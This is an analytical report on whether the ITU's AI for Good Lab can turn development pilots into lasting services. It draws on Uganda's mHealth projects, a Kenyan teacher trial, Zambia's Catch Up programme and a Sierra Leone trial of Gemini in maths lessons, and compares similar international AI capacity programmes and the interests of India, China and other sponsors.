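Development projects often stop at the pilot stage. In its concept note, the ITU promises to help countries move beyond "one-off pilots" by leaving them with datasets and tools that others can reuse. A second team building a crop adviser could then start from the first team's soil data, which should make the next pilot cheaper. It is less clear that reuse would help a pilot become a service, because most pilots do not stop for lack of a dataset.

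Uganda's mobile-health projects are the best-known warning about pilots. Tomlinson and colleagues reported in *Scaling Up mHealth* (2013) that about 23 of the 36 projects in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot phase. By 2012, so many schemes overlapped that the health ministry ordered a halt to new ones until it had approved them. Each scheme had its own donor, phones and reporting forms, and nurses had to deal with all of them. Many of the projects worked in the narrow sense that people could use the software.

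A trial in Kenya identified one reason why good pilots fail when they are expanded. Earlier research had found that extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues randomly assigned some schools to get such a teacher through a charity and others through the education ministry. Scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools but did not rise in the ministry's. The teachers' contracts were the same, but the ministry paid salaries late and supervised less, and the teachers' union opposed the national scheme.

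Relying on showcases is a problem for any programme because a pilot usually has the best staff, close attention from its founders and no organised opponents, and it loses these advantages as it grows. A sandbox also cannot simulate opposition from a union or staff being paid late.

Pilots do sometimes grow, and Zambia's use of an Indian teaching method is a good example. The Indian charity Pratham developed a method of teaching basic reading and arithmetic that groups children by what they can do instead of by age. Zambia's education ministry tried it in 80 schools from 2016 under the name Catch Up, and then extended it to about 1,800. The ministry's own teachers ran the lessons from the start and the method needed little equipment, so officials knew from the pilot roughly what to expect in the larger programme.

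By this standard, the Lab has one advantage. The country has to commit its own staff and money, which gives officials a stake in the project from the start. The payment rule burdens poor governments, but it may also keep out projects that no ministry wants. A ministry that has already budgeted for a chatbot is more likely to fund it again than one that received it as a gift.

### The Sierra Leone trial

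An AI trial in Sierra Leone shows how much a well-run pilot can achieve and how much support it needs. Google and Fab AI, an organisation that works on AI for education, tested the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini models in mathematics lessons. The feature is meant to lead pupils to an answer with questions instead of giving it to them. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District.

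The researchers published their plan in advance and, within each school and grade, randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini. The rest had ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups attended the same one-day training. The Gemini classes used the tool in two of their four weekly mathematics periods for eight weeks. Their teachers introduced each topic, had pupils work in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and then led a discussion. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

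Over eight weeks, scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google and Fab AI equate the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is high partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year, an implied 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations.

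Pupils in Sierra Leone who started with higher scores gained more from the tool. The benefit grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation in starting score, so a pupil one standard deviation above the average would have gained about 0.45, and a pupil one standard deviation below it about 0.06, which is close to nothing. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) of Google DeepMind acknowledges this problem and promises trials in other countries. The tool may help narrow the AI gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries while leaving the country's weakest pupils further behind their classmates.

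Results also differed by grade, which the average doesn't show. Eighth-grade pupils gained about 0.35 standard deviations, but seventh-grade pupils did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in seventh grade, so chance may explain the loss. Still, giving the tool to every seventh-grader in the country would be unwise until someone repeats the trial.

About 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the requested 12 hours of use, whereas only around 5% of people typically take up such tools voluntarily. But a charity placed a monitor at every school in the trial to charge the devices, fix technical problems and report cancelled lessons. An ordinary school would not have this help. The trial had 12 monitors for the 871 pupils in the Gemini classes, or one for about every 73 pupils. At that ratio, a million pupils would need nearly 14,000 monitors.

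A ministry could manage with fewer, but that would be a different programme, and the Kenyan result is a reason to test it before paying for it. The trial's final test also came straight after the lessons, so nobody knows how much of the gain lasts. Google has an interest in a favourable result for its own product, but the advance plan and outside testers limit how much that could have affected the result.

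The trial is much better evidence than anything yet public from the Lab's Sandboxes, because it had a comparison group, a measured outcome and a published result for the pupils who did not benefit. A Lab project's ten-month plan does not require a similar trial, but the team could fit one in if they designed it at the start, since this one needed no more than a few months in classrooms.

### Other programmes with the same aim

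The Lab is one of several international attempts to spread AI capacity, and some of them fill gaps that it leaves.

| Programme | Works mainly with | Provides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good Lab | Governments | Assessment, training, trials, help with computing credits | Launched July 2026 |
| AI Hub for Sustainable Development | African start-ups | Supercomputer and cloud access, mentoring, business partners | First group has finished |
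| UN Blueprint for National AI Strategies | Governments | Help to write a costed national strategy | Launched September 2026, first in Lesotho |
| Global Fund for AI | Countries with the least capacity | Money for skills, computing, data and models | Proposal |

The AI Hub, which Italy's industry ministry runs with UNDP, is the closest rival. It opened in Rome in June 2025. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) describes a six-month course with places for 20 companies that already had customers and needed computing power immediately, and for 100 younger companies that were not ready to use much of it. Separating the two groups was sensible, because a team that has not cleaned its data will waste GPU time.

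The Hub is clearer than the Lab about where its computing power comes from, and it provides that power directly to people who build products. In June 2026 its companies signed seven partnerships with one another and with European firms and institutes. In one, an Italian agricultural institute will check DeepLeaf's models for detecting crop disease. Another firm expressed interest in supplying refurbished phones for offline voice AI, which could reach people the Lab's programme misses. The value of these agreements and expressions of interest will depend on whether they are carried out.

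The Hub covers only Africa, so it excludes Nepal, Peru and Uzbekistan, and it does little to help health ministries judge the products its start-ups want to sell. The Lab's training for officials and its Sandbox could provide that help. A country such as Zambia would benefit from using both, with the Hub supporting its companies and the Lab helping its regulators test those companies' products. According to UNDP, it was already working with the ITU in 2024 to support the Hub's start-ups, so using both would not require a new relationship.

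The UN's strategy blueprint starts earlier. Its first user, Lesotho, is asking how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026). The blueprint is meant to produce a budgeted strategy that the government has adopted, which may determine whether a pilot has any money in its second year. The blueprint also overlaps with the Lab's readiness and policy advice, and Lesotho already has an AI project with the ITU.

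UNICC, the computing centre that serves UN agencies, also runs a sandbox, which is open to member states and is meant to take projects from pilot to production. The ITU's Sandbox is mainly for learning and trials, so a team could in principle start there and move to UNICC's. Otherwise, governments will have two similar facilities with separate entry processes. The same kind of duplication left Uganda's health ministry with so many phones and forms.

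Only the Global Fund would be large enough to pay for the basics in the poorest countries, and it doesn't exist yet. According to UN News (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres told the New Delhi summit in February that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he was still due to present his recommendations. The plan relies on voluntary donations from governments and charities, and rich countries have been cutting aid. If the fund gets its money, it could pay the host's share of a Lab, which would remove the strongest objection to the ITU's cost rules.

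### What India and its partners want

India has several reasons to join the Lab that have little to do with the AI gap. It wants influence in the ITU, where it was seeking votes at the time of the workshop, and it hopes to host the agency's main conference in 2030. It also presents itself as a voice for the Global South, a role it promoted when it chaired the G20 in 2023 and put digital public infrastructure on the group's agenda.

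China wants that role too. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, and Chinese companies give away some of the best open-weight models. The Eastleigh Voice reports that China is among more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity-building. This competition mostly benefits countries receiving the offers. A ministry in Tanzania, for example, can compare Indian and Chinese offers and ask both countries for better terms.

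India also stands to earn money, because a government that adopts Indian standards and software will often hire Indian companies to install and maintain them. This can still be a fair deal for that government, since Indian companies charge less than most Western ones and have experience serving poor users and working in many languages. The government should still write its contracts so that another company can take over the work.

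The other sponsors have interests too. Italy's Hub is part of its Mattei Plan for Africa, which Italy also uses to pursue energy supplies and lower migration. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi introduces the Hub by noting that Africa holds many of the minerals that AI hardware depends on. Microsoft and Amazon give cloud credits to start-ups that may later become customers. An executive of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was due to speak at the launch of Lesotho's strategy work. A sponsor that expects something in return may be more reliable than one that doesn't, because it has a reason to stay after the first year, but its priorities will affect which projects get help.

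The smaller pilot countries get training, contacts and some standing from the Lab, and they can accept India's help without agreeing to follow its lead. Nepal has particular reason to be cautious. In late 2015 a blockade on the Indian border cut off fuel and medicine for months. Nepal blamed India, which denied responsibility, and Nepali governments have since tried to depend less on India. Indian speech models would carry little political risk for Nepal if its ministries could download them and run them on machines in Kathmandu. Access to chips in Mumbai would be more useful for some projects, but India could quickly withdraw it.
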